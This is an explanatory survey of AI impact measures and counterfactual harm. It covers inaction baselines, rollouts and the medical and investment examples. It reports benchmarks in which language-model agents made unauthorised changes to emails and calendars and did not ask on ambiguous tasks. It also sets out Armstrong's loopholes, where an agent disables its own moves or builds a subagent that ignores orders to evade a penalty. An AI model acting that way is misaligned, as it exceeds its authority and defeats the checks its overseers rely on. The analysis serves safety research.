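Other researchers have kept inaction as the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes a form of attainable utility preservation the fourth of five ranked objectives for an AI assistant. It ranks below deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, but above the assistant's task. In Nayebi's model, the assistant can act, wait for a human decision or shut down, but it cannot do nothing, so inaction is used only to calculate the penalty. Nayebi supports the design with mathematical proofs.

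Penalties can also target a particular kind of harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do each other favours, some of which damaged the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage reduced the harmful share of these risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and lowered the success rate of the agents asking for help by the same amount.

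A list of permissions can replace the counterfactual baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares each change an agent makes to emails, calendars and support tickets with the changes its user authorised. Sending an email the user asked for deviates from inaction, but it doesn't count as an unauthorised change because it is on the list. In tests on 201 office tasks, 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%.

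This approach needs no model of what would have happened otherwise, but somebody has to write the list for every task, and the request does not always make clear what belongs on it. In 45 of the tasks the request was ambiguous, for example because two emails matched the user's description. The list for these tasks was empty because the agent should have asked what the user meant. The models made a change without asking in 38.8% of those runs, although they had been instructed to ask.

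## Delayed effects, unsafe inaction and preferences that change over time

The stepwise inaction baseline resets after every action, so the agent has no reason to put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, but the baseline also misses delayed damage. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the vase is still in the air and is as intact as it would be if the agent had held on. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing at the last step would not have saved it, so the baseline also includes a broken vase and the agent receives no penalty.

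### Looking ahead with inaction rollouts

The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from a given state onward. The designer compares a rollout from the actual state with one from the baseline state. The vase falls and breaks in the first but stays in the agent's grip in the second, so the penalty applies as soon as the agent lets go.

Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at a single future step, which misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare them at every step, using

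rollout value of s = (1 − γ) × sum over k = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵏ × V(N(s, k)).

Here N(s, k) is again the state reached from s after k steps of doing nothing. V measures the value of a state, for example by how easily the agent could reach another state from it, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Suppose V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it breaks, and γ is 0.9. If the vase breaks after three steps, the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271. Holding on to the vase would give 1, so dropping it lowers the value by 0.729, or 0.9³. If the vase took ten steps to break, dropping it would lower the value by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A single comparison five steps ahead would detect the first breakage but not the second.

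Lindner and colleagues object that these rollouts assume the agent does nothing after its current action. An agent considering a jump, for example, cannot account for how it would land. They suggest that the rollout should follow another policy, such as the one the agent intends to use.

### The open door and the red light

The assumption that the agent freezes causes trouble when a task requires the agent to start something it should later stop. Krakovna's first case is the shopping trip with the open door and the vase. Suppose reaching the shop earns 10 points, a broken vase loses 3, and the time taken to close the door loses 1. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent loses the 3 points when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes it, so it scores 7 if it leaves the door open and 6 if it closes it. Under the inaction baseline, it scores 7 if it leaves the door open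 and 9 if it closes it.

In the second case, an agent drives along a straight road towards its destination. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps a constant speed unless the agent acts. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing the road. The rollout predicts the collision when the agent first accelerates, so the agent receives the penalty then, whether or not it later stops. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome. Driving on adds no further penalty, but braking probably would, because it departs from the default. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with one in which the car never set off and the pedestrian is unharmed, so it gives the agent a reason to brake.

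In a comment on Krakovna's post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the second case shows that the agent needs to be told more about what things mean, since killing a pedestrian is bad but startling a pigeon into flight is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should distinguish them by giving the pedestrian's death more weight.

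Krakovna concludes that there is a tradeoff between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own effects. Braking offsets earlier acceleration, just as closing a door offsets opening it. A baseline that leaves out the agent's earlier actions removes the incentive to put the rescued vase back, but also the incentive to brake. The starting-state baseline avoids this tradeoff, but it creates an interference incentive.

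### Proposed remedies

Krakovna prefers to combine the inaction baseline with a reward that continues for as long as the task stays done. If the agent loses 1 point per step while the vase is intact, any reward above 1 point per step makes the vase worth keeping. The designer must therefore be able to recognise every state in which the task is done. Krakovna thinks this is a reasonable demand because it concerns what the agent should do, which is easier to specify than an open-ended list of side effects to avoid.

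Besides the objections about tasks with no finished state and about shutdown, Lindner and colleagues point out that the finished state may itself have bad side effects. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore those side effects.

Krakovna's other remedy, for designers who cannot write such a reward, is to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. After the agent is rewarded for rescuing the vase, the baseline becomes what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The vase is now safe by default, so putting it back counts as damage. On the shopping trip, the agent earns no reward until it reaches the shop, so the baseline still starts from when the door was closed, and the agent avoids a penalty by closing the door behind it.

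This requires rewards to be rare and to mark real achievements. Designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning. A reward for getting through the door would restart the baseline with the door open, so the vase would break by default and the agent would have no reason to go back. Krakovna adds that the designer still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the task to catch delayed effects.

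*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing for the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door within the period, but no reason to undo changes made long ago, which people may have come to rely on. It might still put a rescued vase back within the period, and the comparison would miss any damage that occurred after the period ended.

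### When doing nothing is dangerous

All these remedies still use inaction for comparison. Inaction is usually harmless for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues note that a driver who does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. The stepwise baseline has this problem throughout the journey, and the inaction baseline has it too if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

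When the default is dangerous, the agent also avoids penalties for other damage. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but it works only for driving, and a general penalty was meant to avoid the need for separate rules for each task.

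Inaction baselines can also make an agent too passive. In a chaotic environment, where tiny disturbances grow, almost any movement eventually changes the weather. Lindner and colleagues argue that every action therefore looks like a large deviation from doing nothing. A high penalty weight keeps the agent still, while a low one lets it act but may also let it cause damage, because the penalty does not distinguish a different pattern of clouds from a hurricane. Better predictions make this worse, since the agent foresees more of the differences its actions make. Describing the world more coarsely helps only partly, because the weather is a coarse feature too.

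They favour comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular histories, an idea from earlier work. Moving around changes which days are stormy but hardly changes the chance of a storm, so the penalty would be small.

Averaging over chance events avoids penalising harmless chaos but lets the agent swap one breakage for another, as an example in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* shows. A visitor enters a room and knocks over a vase on 10% of occasions. The agent should neither stop the visitor nor break the vase. But an agent that always stopped the visitor and broke the vase 10% of the time would leave the probability of breakage unchanged. The paper therefore argues that the comparison should hold the chance events fixed, as in the calculation for the garden's particular summer, but says it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

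### What happens by default, or what should happen

These cases raise the question of whether a baseline ought to be good. A commenter on Krakovna's post, adamShimi, observed that the default is sometimes what should happen and sometimes, as with the pedestrian, what should not. Perhaps an agent should pay for departing from a good default but not from a bad one. Krakovna answered that the baseline describes only what happens by default. Its job is to filter out events the agent did not cause, and saying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment. If someone dies while an agent sits unused, the death is not part of the agent's impact. (Harm by omission, where the agent had a duty to act, is a separate problem.)

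That answer works well for the inaction baseline, which imagines an agent that never acted. It works less well for the stepwise baseline, because the pedestrian is in danger only because the agent accelerated. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy, which is a different requirement. Turner suggested in the same discussion that designers could replace inaction with a simple policy trained to represent normal behaviour. This would bring back some judgement about what should happen, but a car whose default was to follow the road would at least be penalised for the spilled coffee.

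### An agent that restricts itself

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure impact by what the agent could do next. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) points out that an agent can therefore reduce its penalty by restricting its own future actions.

In Armstrong's gridworld, a robot earns 1 point for reaching a blue button, discounted by γ for each move it takes. Its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red button, which is 8 moves away at the start. The direct route to the blue button takes 9 moves and passes right beside the red one, while a winding route takes 28 moves and keeps the robot at least 8 moves from the red button.

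Suppose γ is 0.9, the penalty has a weight of 1, and only gains in ability count. The direct route earns 0.9⁹, or 0.39. But the robot's ability to reach the red button is worth 0.9 when it is beside the button, compared with 0.9⁸ = 0.43 at the start, so the penalty for that step alone is 0.47. The robot is better off taking the winding route and earning 0.9²⁸, or 0.05. But if it can first disable its own ability to turn, it can walk straight past the red button without being able to reach it, and keep the full 0.39.

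Armstrong describes this kind of problem as time inconsistency, meaning that an agent's present preferences differ from those of its later self, so the agent may benefit from restricting its later choices. A person locks away the biscuits because their later self will want them. The robot's case is odder, since its later self had no wish to press the red button. The robot gives up an option that matters only in calculating its penalty.

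In a comment on Krakovna's post, Armstrong argued that the stepwise baseline gives an agent an incentive to restrict itself, but the argument applies to all three baselines. The starting-state and inaction baselines are identical in the gridworld because nothing else moves there. For the stepwise baseline, suppose a robot's route takes it from 7 moves away from the red button to 3 and back to 7, and both gains and losses count. With γ at 0.9, approaching the button adds a penalty of 0.9³ − 0.9⁷ = 0.25, and retreating adds the same amount, for a total of 0.50. If the robot first restricts itself so that it can never reach the button in under 43 moves, wherever it walks, it receives a single, slightly smaller penalty of 0.9⁷ − 0.9⁴³ = 0.47. With γ at 0.95, the penalties are 0.32 for walking freely and 0.59 for the restriction, so the incentive exists under this baseline but not in every case.

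A designer could treat the disabled move as part of the state of the world. The robot's preferences would then be formally consistent, because it would prefer states in which it can do less, but its behavior would not change. A penalty based only on things outside the robot, such as the number of broken vases, would not reward disabling the move.

### Building a second agent

A robot can also keep its own abilities unchanged and build another robot to do the work. In Armstrong's gridworld, the second robot walks past the red button to the blue one in 9 moves. The first robot stays where it is, 8 moves from the red button, so its penalty is zero. This is better than the 28-move route if construction takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty.

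The first robot must give up some control for this to work. If the second robot would obey a shout of "go south", the first could get the red button pressed in one move, and its measured ability would rise. It therefore programs the second robot in advance to ignore such orders.

The loophole is even wider under the stepwise baseline. Once the second robot is running, the first does nothing forever, which by definition incurs no penalty. Only the construction could be penalized, and the first robot can avoid that by programming the second to wait two turns before acting freely. Inaction rollouts help here because they also cover what happens after those two turns. The second robot could get around them by behaving well whenever the first follows the policy assumed in the rollout and acting freely otherwise, but this fails if that policy is to do nothing, because the first robot really does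 nothing and so never signals that the second is free.

Penalties for losing ability are harder to evade. If the first robot has to give its legs to the second, it is penalised because it can no longer reach the red button itself, unless the second robot remains under its orders. Armstrong concludes that the loophole undermines attainable utility preservation, which is meant to limit an agent's power, more than relative reachability, which penalises only losses. Naiff and Goel have less confidence in relative reachability, because an agent that has gained enough power can do great damage while keeping all its options open. They add that an agent might not need to build anything if it could persuade a person to do the work.

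One reply, which Armstrong quotes in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, is to add an auxiliary reward for reaching any state other than the one before the second agent existed. The inaction rollout stays in that state unless there is a second agent, in which case it leaves at some point and earns the reward. Building the second agent therefore changes the auxiliary value and incurs a penalty.

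Armstrong objects that this requires a general way to identify a second agent, which nobody has. This objection seems too strong, since the designer only needs to recognise the earlier state, which could be the starting state. Armstrong's other objection is harder to answer. The penalty for building the second agent has to exceed the penalty for not building it, but a robot that is penalised once and then stands idle may still receive a smaller total penalty than one that does the whole job itself.

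Another possible fix is to penalise the agent whenever anyone or anything becomes better able to achieve the auxiliary goals. A commenter on Armstrong's post warned that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at achieving them, because the penalty would not distinguish people from machines the agent has built.

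## Harm as a shortfall from what would have happened

Penalties for side effects measure how much an agent changes the world, or its own power to change it, but not whether anyone ends up worse off. A designer who wants to protect a particular person needs a comparison based on that person's welfare.

On a standard philosophical view, called the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone overall if they would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. If a rescuer saves your life but breaks your leg, you have probably benefited overall, although the broken leg is a harm taken by itself. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls this probably the most widely held account, and the abstract of Adam Wingårdh's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of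 harm* (LSE, 2026) still describes counterfactual accounts as dominant.

Carlson criticises the comparative account but grants that it has strengths, such as explaining why death can be bad for the person who dies. Someone killed in an accident tomorrow loses the good years they would otherwise have had, whether or not being dead is a bad state. On a rival account, to harm someone is to cause them a bad state such as pain, disease or death. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of somebody's lottery winnings has harmed them, although owning half a jackpot is not a bad state. The comparative account also has trouble with preemption, where a second threat would have hurt the person anyway.

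### The harm formula

Richens and colleagues turned this account into a number that an agent can use. They replaced "had it not been done" with a default action, written here as a₀. The harm done by action a is then

h(a, x, y) = sum over y* of P(Y(a₀) = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(a₀, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)).

- x stands for circumstances that the action cannot affect, such as a patient's medical history, and y is the outcome that followed.
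- U is the utility of the person affected, meaning how good the result is for them. The agent may have quite different goals.
- y* is an outcome that the default action might have produced. P(Y(a₀) = y* | a, x, y) is the probability that it would have done so, given everything that actually happened.
- max(0, …) is the person's shortfall from the default. If they are better off than they would have been, it is zero.

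The formula for benefit, b(a, x, y), swaps the two utilities, so it counts only gains. Both formulas apply once the outcome is known, as when the family judges its garden in September. To choose an action, an agent averages h or b over its possible outcomes, which gives the expected harm E[h] or the expected benefit E[b].

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The two treatments mentioned earlier both raise survival from 50% to 80%. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction.

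Richens and colleagues' model assumes that the allergy is equally common among patients who would survive untreated and patients who would not. Out of every 100 patients, we then get:

| Patient's fate | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Survives only if treated | 30 | 40 |
| Dies only if treated | 0 | 10 |
| Dies with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |

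Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is no treatment. The second row then gives the expected benefit, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. The third row gives the expected harm, which is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

The formula also measures the harm in individual deaths. A patient who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, so the harm is 0. A patient who dies after treatment 2 had a 50% chance of surviving untreated, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die after treatment 2, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, as in the table.

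Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default:

E[b] − E[h] = E[U(a)] − E[U(a₀)].

This is because max(0, u) − max(0, −u) = u for any number u. If u is the difference between a person's actual utility and their utility under the default, the first term is their benefit and the second is their harm. Averaging over everyone gives the theorem. In the example, 0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1 both equal 0.8 − 0.5.

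Treatment 2 saves ten more people than treatment 1 but also kills ten more, so an agent that maximises survival is indifferent between the two. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

These figures depend on the default. If treatment 1 is standard care and serves as the default, treatment 2 harms the 16 patients in 100 who die from it but would have survived with treatment 1, and it benefits another 16. Treatment 1 has zero harm by definition, and so would treatment 2 if guidelines made it the default, even when a patient died of the allergy. Richens and colleagues reply that zero harm does not show that the default is safe, since any action is harmless compared with itself. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* that with three or more treatments, pairwise comparisons of how many people are harmed can form a cycle.

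### Giving harm extra weight

To make an agent prefer treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract harm from utility a second time. The harm-penalised utility is

V = U − λh,

where λ is the agent's harm aversion. By the theorem, its expected value is

E[V] = E[U(a₀)] + E[b] − (1 + λ)E[h].

The agent accepts an extra unit of expected harm only if it comes with at least 1 + λ extra units of expected benefit. With λ = 2, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6.

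Suppose somebody improves treatment 2 so that it saves 45 patients in 100 instead of 40, while still killing 10 who would have lived. Survival rises to 85%, and the score is 0.85 − 0.1λ. The agent prefers the improved treatment to treatment 1 if λ is below 0.5, and prefers treatment 1 if λ is above 0.5.

A high λ can also lead the agent to withhold a treatment that works. When the original treatment 2 is the only one available, the agent compares its score of 0.8 − 0.1λ with a score of 0.5 for doing nothing, so it treats no one if λ is above 3. Out of every 100 patients, 10 whom the treatment would have killed then survive, but 40 whom it would have saved die. Those 40 deaths don't count as harm because doing nothing is the default.

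*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) develops a similar idea for outcomes that are either good or bad. It sorts people into the same four groups as the table above. The designer can then give more weight to the loss from treating someone the treatment harms than to the gain from treating someone it helps. When the two weights are equal, the score reduces to an ordinary one based on observed outcomes.

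### The investment assistant

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion, and Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investor called Alice. She has put $80 into the stock market and expects a normally distributed return with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. There is about a 16% chance that the return will be negative. Her AI assistant can do one of three things:

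- multiply her investment by any number K from 0 to 20, which multiplies the return by K;
- make a clever trade that adds exactly $10 to whatever the return turns out to be;
- cancel the investment and give her back $80.

The default is to leave the investment alone, which is the same as choosing K = 1.

An assistant that maximises the average return chooses K = 20, for an average of $2,000. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

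A risk-averse assistant maximises the average minus λ times the variance. Multiplying the investment by K scores 100K − 10,000K²λ. The best K is 1/(200λ), if that is at most 20, and it scores 1/(4λ). The clever trade scores 110 − 10,000λ, and cancelling scores 80.

The clever trade beats cancelling only if λ is below 0.003, but at those values multiplying the investment scores higher than either. At λ = 0.003, the best multiple scores 83.3, while the clever trade and cancelling both score 80. Once λ exceeds 0.003125, cancelling is best. So as λ rises, the assistant switches directly from multiplying Alice's investment by 1.6 to cancelling it, and it never accepts the free $10.

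The trade adds no risk, but this objective penalizes it for the full variance of the market, which Alice had already accepted. Cancelling removes that variance, so the objective rewards the assistant for cancelling.

The example slightly overstates the case against risk aversion. Anyone with λ above 0.002 would rather keep $80 than make Alice's investment, since 100 − 10,000λ is then less than 80. The assistant cancels only if it is more cautious than Alice's decision implies she is. If it shared her attitude to risk, it would multiply her investment by at least 2.5, but it would still pass up the free $10.

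A harm-averse assistant maximises the average return minus λ times the expected harm:

- The clever trade never leaves Alice worse off than the default, so it scores 110 whatever λ is.
- Cancelling harms her whenever the market would have paid more than $80. The expected harm is about $50.70, so cancelling scores 80 − 50.7λ and never beats the trade.
- Multiplying the investment by more than 1 harms her only when the return is negative. The expected harm is about $8.33 for each unit of K above 1.

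At K = 20, the expected harm is about $158, so the score is 2,000 − 158λ, and the assistant takes the sure $10 only if λ is above about 11.9. Even at λ = 10, where it requires $11 of benefit for each dollar of harm, it still multiplies Alice's investment by 20. Harm aversion stops the assistant from cancelling a good investment, but only very strong harm aversion makes it cautious.

Comparing outcomes with the default fixes the problem even when gains and losses count equally. Suppose the risk-averse assistant first subtracts what Alice would have received anyway, then calculates the average and variance of the difference. The clever trade now has an average gain of $10 and no variance, and it is the best option once λ exceeds 0.025. Cancelling has an average gain of −$20 and a variance of 10,000, so it is never best.

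### Why a factual objective can fail

A designer might try to get the same behaviour without counterfactuals. In the medical example, the designer could keep a factual objective but deduct extra points for deaths after treatment 2. The agent would then choose treatment 1, as the doctors do.

Now suppose the disease or the drugs change, so that treatment 1 kills ten patients in 100 who would have lived, while treatment 2 harms nobody. Survival is still 50% without treatment and 80% with either treatment. The adjusted objective gives every option the same score as before, because it depends only on actions and outcomes, and their statistics have not changed. The agent therefore still chooses treatment 1, which is now the harmful one. Retraining doesn't help, because the new outcome data are statistically identical to the old.

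Richens and colleagues generalise this. They call an action strictly harmful if another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful in a given environment if an agent could maximise it and still choose such an action. They prove three results about what happens when the environment changes how actions produce outcomes, while the person's utility function stays the same:

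- Harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful, in any environment, as long as λ is above zero.
- The person's own expected utility is strictly harmful after some change in the environment.
- The same is true of every other factual objective, including one learned from human feedback.

The second and third results require that outcomes matter enough to the person. For any two of the actions involved, the best outcome under one must be better than the worst outcome under the other. The second result needs this for the default and one other action, and the third needs it for the default and two others. The condition would fail for a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated.

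The first result follows from the definition. If another action produced at least as much utility and less harm, it would have a higher harm-penalised utility, so the agent would have chosen it.

The proof of the third uses the fact that outcome statistics don't determine how much harm a treatment does. Suppose 20 in 100 patients die with a treatment and 50 in 100 would die without it. The 20 who die might all have died anyway, or they might all have lived without the treatment. The same two death rates are therefore consistent with harm to anywhere from 0 to 20 patients per 100.

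The proof takes two actions with equal expected utility and, to begin with, equal expected harm. It then constructs two environments in which every action has the same outcome statistics as before. In one, the first action does more harm than the second, and in the other it does less. A factual objective ranks the actions the same way in both environments, so it must get one of them wrong. If it ranks them equally, it permits the worse choice in both. (When the two actions start with unequal harm, the proof first dilutes the more harmful one by mixing it with the default.)

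These theorems show that a bad environment exists for each factual objective, but not how common such environments are or whether a deployed system is likely to encounter one. Several details of the definitions further limit the scope of the theorems.

An agent that maximises expected utility itself can make a strictly harmful choice only if a less harmful option has exactly the same expected utility, because it never passes over an option with more. If treatment 2 saved even one more patient in a million than treatment 1, choosing it would no longer count as strictly harmful. People who care about harm might still object to that choice, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

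The third result has a trivial exception. An objective that gives a point for taking the default and nothing for anything else is factual, and it never leads to a strictly harmful choice when the default is available, because the default has zero harm. The proof excludes this case by limiting the agent to options other than the pure default. The exception does little to help a designer, because an agent that only ever took the default would be useless.

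The most important qualification is that the harm-penalised agent chooses correctly before and after the two treatments swap roles only because the theorem assumes it has the correct causal model each time. An agent that had to learn the model from survival rates alone could not detect the swap either. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the model is unlikely to be known in complex settings, which leaves open whether anyone can estimate the harm. The theorems do show that even an agent with the right model would need an objective that used it.

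### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues also applied their measure to a model based on clinical data. *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016) had combined five trials of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. The trials measured patients' improvement on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, a 30-item symptom score. On the combined curve, the average improvement over placebo peaks at 10.4 points at 19.3 mg a day, then falls slightly at higher doses.

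Richens and colleagues used a dose of zero as the default and the improvement in symptoms as the utility. With λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Accepting 0.2% less than the maximum effect reduced the expected harm by 50%, and accepting 2% less reduced it by 90%.

The trade-off is so favourable because the effect curve is almost flat near its peak, so lowering the dose slightly barely reduces the effect. But the spread of possible effects keeps growing with the dose, and so does the chance that the drug is worse than no treatment.

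The harm is small in absolute terms. With the published parameters, the harm formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points at the peak dose, compared with an average improvement of 10.4. A 90% reduction in harm therefore spares each patient less than 0.005 points on average, while a 2% loss of effect reduces the improvement by about 0.2 points, roughly 40 times as much. This is why λ has to be so large before the dose changes noticeably. Richens and colleagues consider a large λ appropriate in medicine, where regulators expect benefits to far outweigh harms.

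The model also gives little information about harm to individual patients. The spread that Richens and colleagues use comes from Crippa and Orsini's uncertainty about the average curve, not from differences between patients. Within the trials, patients' changes in score had standard deviations of 18 to 29 points. That variation drops out of the harm calculation because, in the model, a patient's deviation from the average is the same at every dose. The expected harm of 0.005 points therefore reflects the risk that the drug is worse than placebo on average, not how many patients it makes worse.

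Even that risk is an overestimate, because Richens and colleagues treat the errors in the curve's two coefficients as independent, although Crippa and Orsini report that they tend to offset each other. As a result, the model's standard deviation at the peak dose is about 4 points, whereas Crippa and Orsini's confidence interval of 7.5 to 13.3 implies about 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the expected harm is practically zero.

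A more familiar reason for doctors to prefer a lower dose is to avoid side effects. Crippa and Orsini estimate that 10.4 mg a day achieves 80% of the maximum effect, and suggest that this dose could help avoid them. Richens and colleagues leave side effects out of their calculation because their utility includes only the symptom score. Their example shows how to compute harm from a dose-response model, but it is not evidence that standard doses of aripiprazole are needlessly harmful.

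### Harm over a series of decisions

Richens and colleagues suggest extending their approach to reinforcement learning by subtracting λ times the harm from the reward at each step. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) develops a version that subtracts a multiple of the harm rate, the probability that a person does worse under the chosen action than under a reference action.

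In the opening example, four patients each choose between surgery and medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half the time it turns out worse for the patient than medication would have. With surgery first and medication second, the total is 29 and the harm rate falls from a half to a quarter.

A harm rate counts a patient who loses one point the same as a patient who loses a hundred. Richens and colleagues' formula would count the second loss a hundred times as heavily. Li and colleagues also define a harm value that measures the size of the loss, but they focus on the rate. To calculate either, they have to assume how strongly a patient's outcomes under the two actions are correlated. They cannot estimate this correlation from the data, so they recommend trying a range of values.

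*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the same definition to the harm an AI system would expect based on its internal model of the world, which may be inaccurate. An observer who sees only the system's behaviour can put limits on this expected harm but generally cannot work out its exact value.

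## Whether counterfactual harm can be estimated and ranked consistently

Suppose a trial assigns patients at random to a drug or to no treatment, and half of the patients in each group survive. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save half of all patients and kill the other half, who would have survived without it. Both possibilities produce the same survival rates, so the trial is compatible with any harm rate from 0% to 50%.

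The harm rate here is the share of patients who would survive without the treatment but die with it. Call it h, and let p₀ and p₁ be the survival rates without and with treatment. Everyone the treatment harms would survive without it and die with it, so h cannot exceed p₀ or 1 − p₁. The patients who would survive untreated either die if treated or survive both ways. Those who survive both ways make up at most p₁ of all patients, so h is at least p₀ − p₁. Together,

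max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) gives an example in which 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it. These rates imply that the treatment harms between 0% and 21% of patients and benefits between 28% and 49%. A larger trial would measure the two recovery rates more precisely but would not narrow these ranges. Each range shrinks to a single figure only if everyone or no one recovers in either the treated or untreated group.

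A trial can prove that a treatment harms somebody only if fewer patients survive with it than without it, because otherwise the lower limit on the share of patients harmed is zero. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, conclude that searching for counterfactual harm detects harm in exactly the same cases as comparing average outcomes.

Sometimes the range of possible harm rates is narrow enough to settle a decision. Both treatments that Richens and colleagues compare raise survival from 50% to 80%, so each harms at most 20% of patients. With harm aversion λ, treating a patient scores at least 0.8 − 0.2λ and doing nothing scores 0.5. An agent with λ below 1.5 should therefore treat, whatever the true harm rate. If λ is above 1.5 and the agent assumes the 20% harm rate, it treats nobody, even if the treatment is harmless.

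### More information about patients

Information about individual patients can narrow the range. In the trial with 50% survival, suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. In the first, 80% survive with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the figures are reversed. The drug then harms 0% to 20% of the first group and 60% to 80% of the second, so the overall harm rate is between 30% and 50%. The test also makes the harm rate less important, because doctors can give the drug to only the first group and raise overall survival to 80%.

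Patients' own choices can play the same role as the blood test. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl devised an example, which Dawid and Senn analyse, in which a trial finds recovery rates of 49% with treatment and 21% without it for both men and women. Researchers also have records of patients who chose for themselves:

| Outside the trial | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Took the treatment and recovered | 49% | 19% |
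| Took the treatment and did not recover | 21% | 51% |
| Declined and recovered | 21% | 21% |
| Declined and did not recover | 9% | 9% |

According to the trial, 49% of men would recover if treated. Outside the trial, 49% of men took the treatment and recovered. These are all the men who would recover if treated, so none of the men who decline treatment would recover with it. Since 21% of men decline and recover, the treatment would harm exactly 21% of men.

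Among women, 21% would recover untreated. The same share declined the treatment and recovered, so they account for every woman who would recover untreated. None of the women who take the treatment would recover without it, so it cannot harm them. The trial also implies that 49% of women would recover if treated. Only 19% took the treatment and recovered, so the other 30% must be women who decline it. Since 30% of women decline, every woman who declines would recover if treated, and the treatment harms no women.

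Mueller and Pearl take such cases to show that good decisions need counterfactuals. Dawid and Senn reply that the harm rate can mislead a doctor. Treatment harms 21% of men and benefits 49%, so a doctor who counts harm three times as heavily as benefit would leave men untreated, because 3 × 21 is more than 49. Only 21% of men would then recover, compared with 49% if they were treated.

Doctors would do better to ask each man whether he wants treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud calculate that treatment raises the recovery rate by 70 percentage points among men who want to be treated and lowers the rate by 70 points among men who do not. If doctors follow each man's choice, 70% of men recover. This calculation requires only a comparison of averages within each group.

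The example is extreme, since no man who failed to recover would have recovered had he chosen differently. The method also requires the patients in the trial to resemble those outside it. Dawid and Senn doubt that this is realistic, and cite a study of arthritis drugs that consisted of two trials with nearly identical protocols. Patients who took lumiracoxib in one trial had different outcomes from those who took it in the other.

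### Which losses a trial can estimate

Koch and Imai ask which counterfactual losses researchers can estimate without knowing how each person's potential outcomes under different decisions are related. They assume strong ignorability, which has two conditions. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision each person received must be unrelated to their potential outcomes, and every decision must have had some chance of being made. A trial that randomises people among all the options meets both conditions. The first fails if a doctor favours patients who look healthier in ways that aren't recorded, and the second fails if a judge detains everyone charged with a certain offence.

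Under strong ignorability, the data reveal the distribution of outcomes under each decision separately. Koch and Imai prove that this is enough to compare the expected losses of any two policies if and only if the loss is additive, meaning that it has the form

ℓ(d; y₀, y₁, y₂, …) = w₀(d, y₀) + w₁(d, y₁) + w₂(d, y₂) + … + c(y₀, y₁, y₂, …).

Each w depends on the decision d and on one potential outcome. The last term, c, can combine the outcomes in any way, but it does not depend on the decision, so it cancels when we compare policies. We can estimate the expected loss itself, rather than just differences between policies, only if the loss can be written without c.

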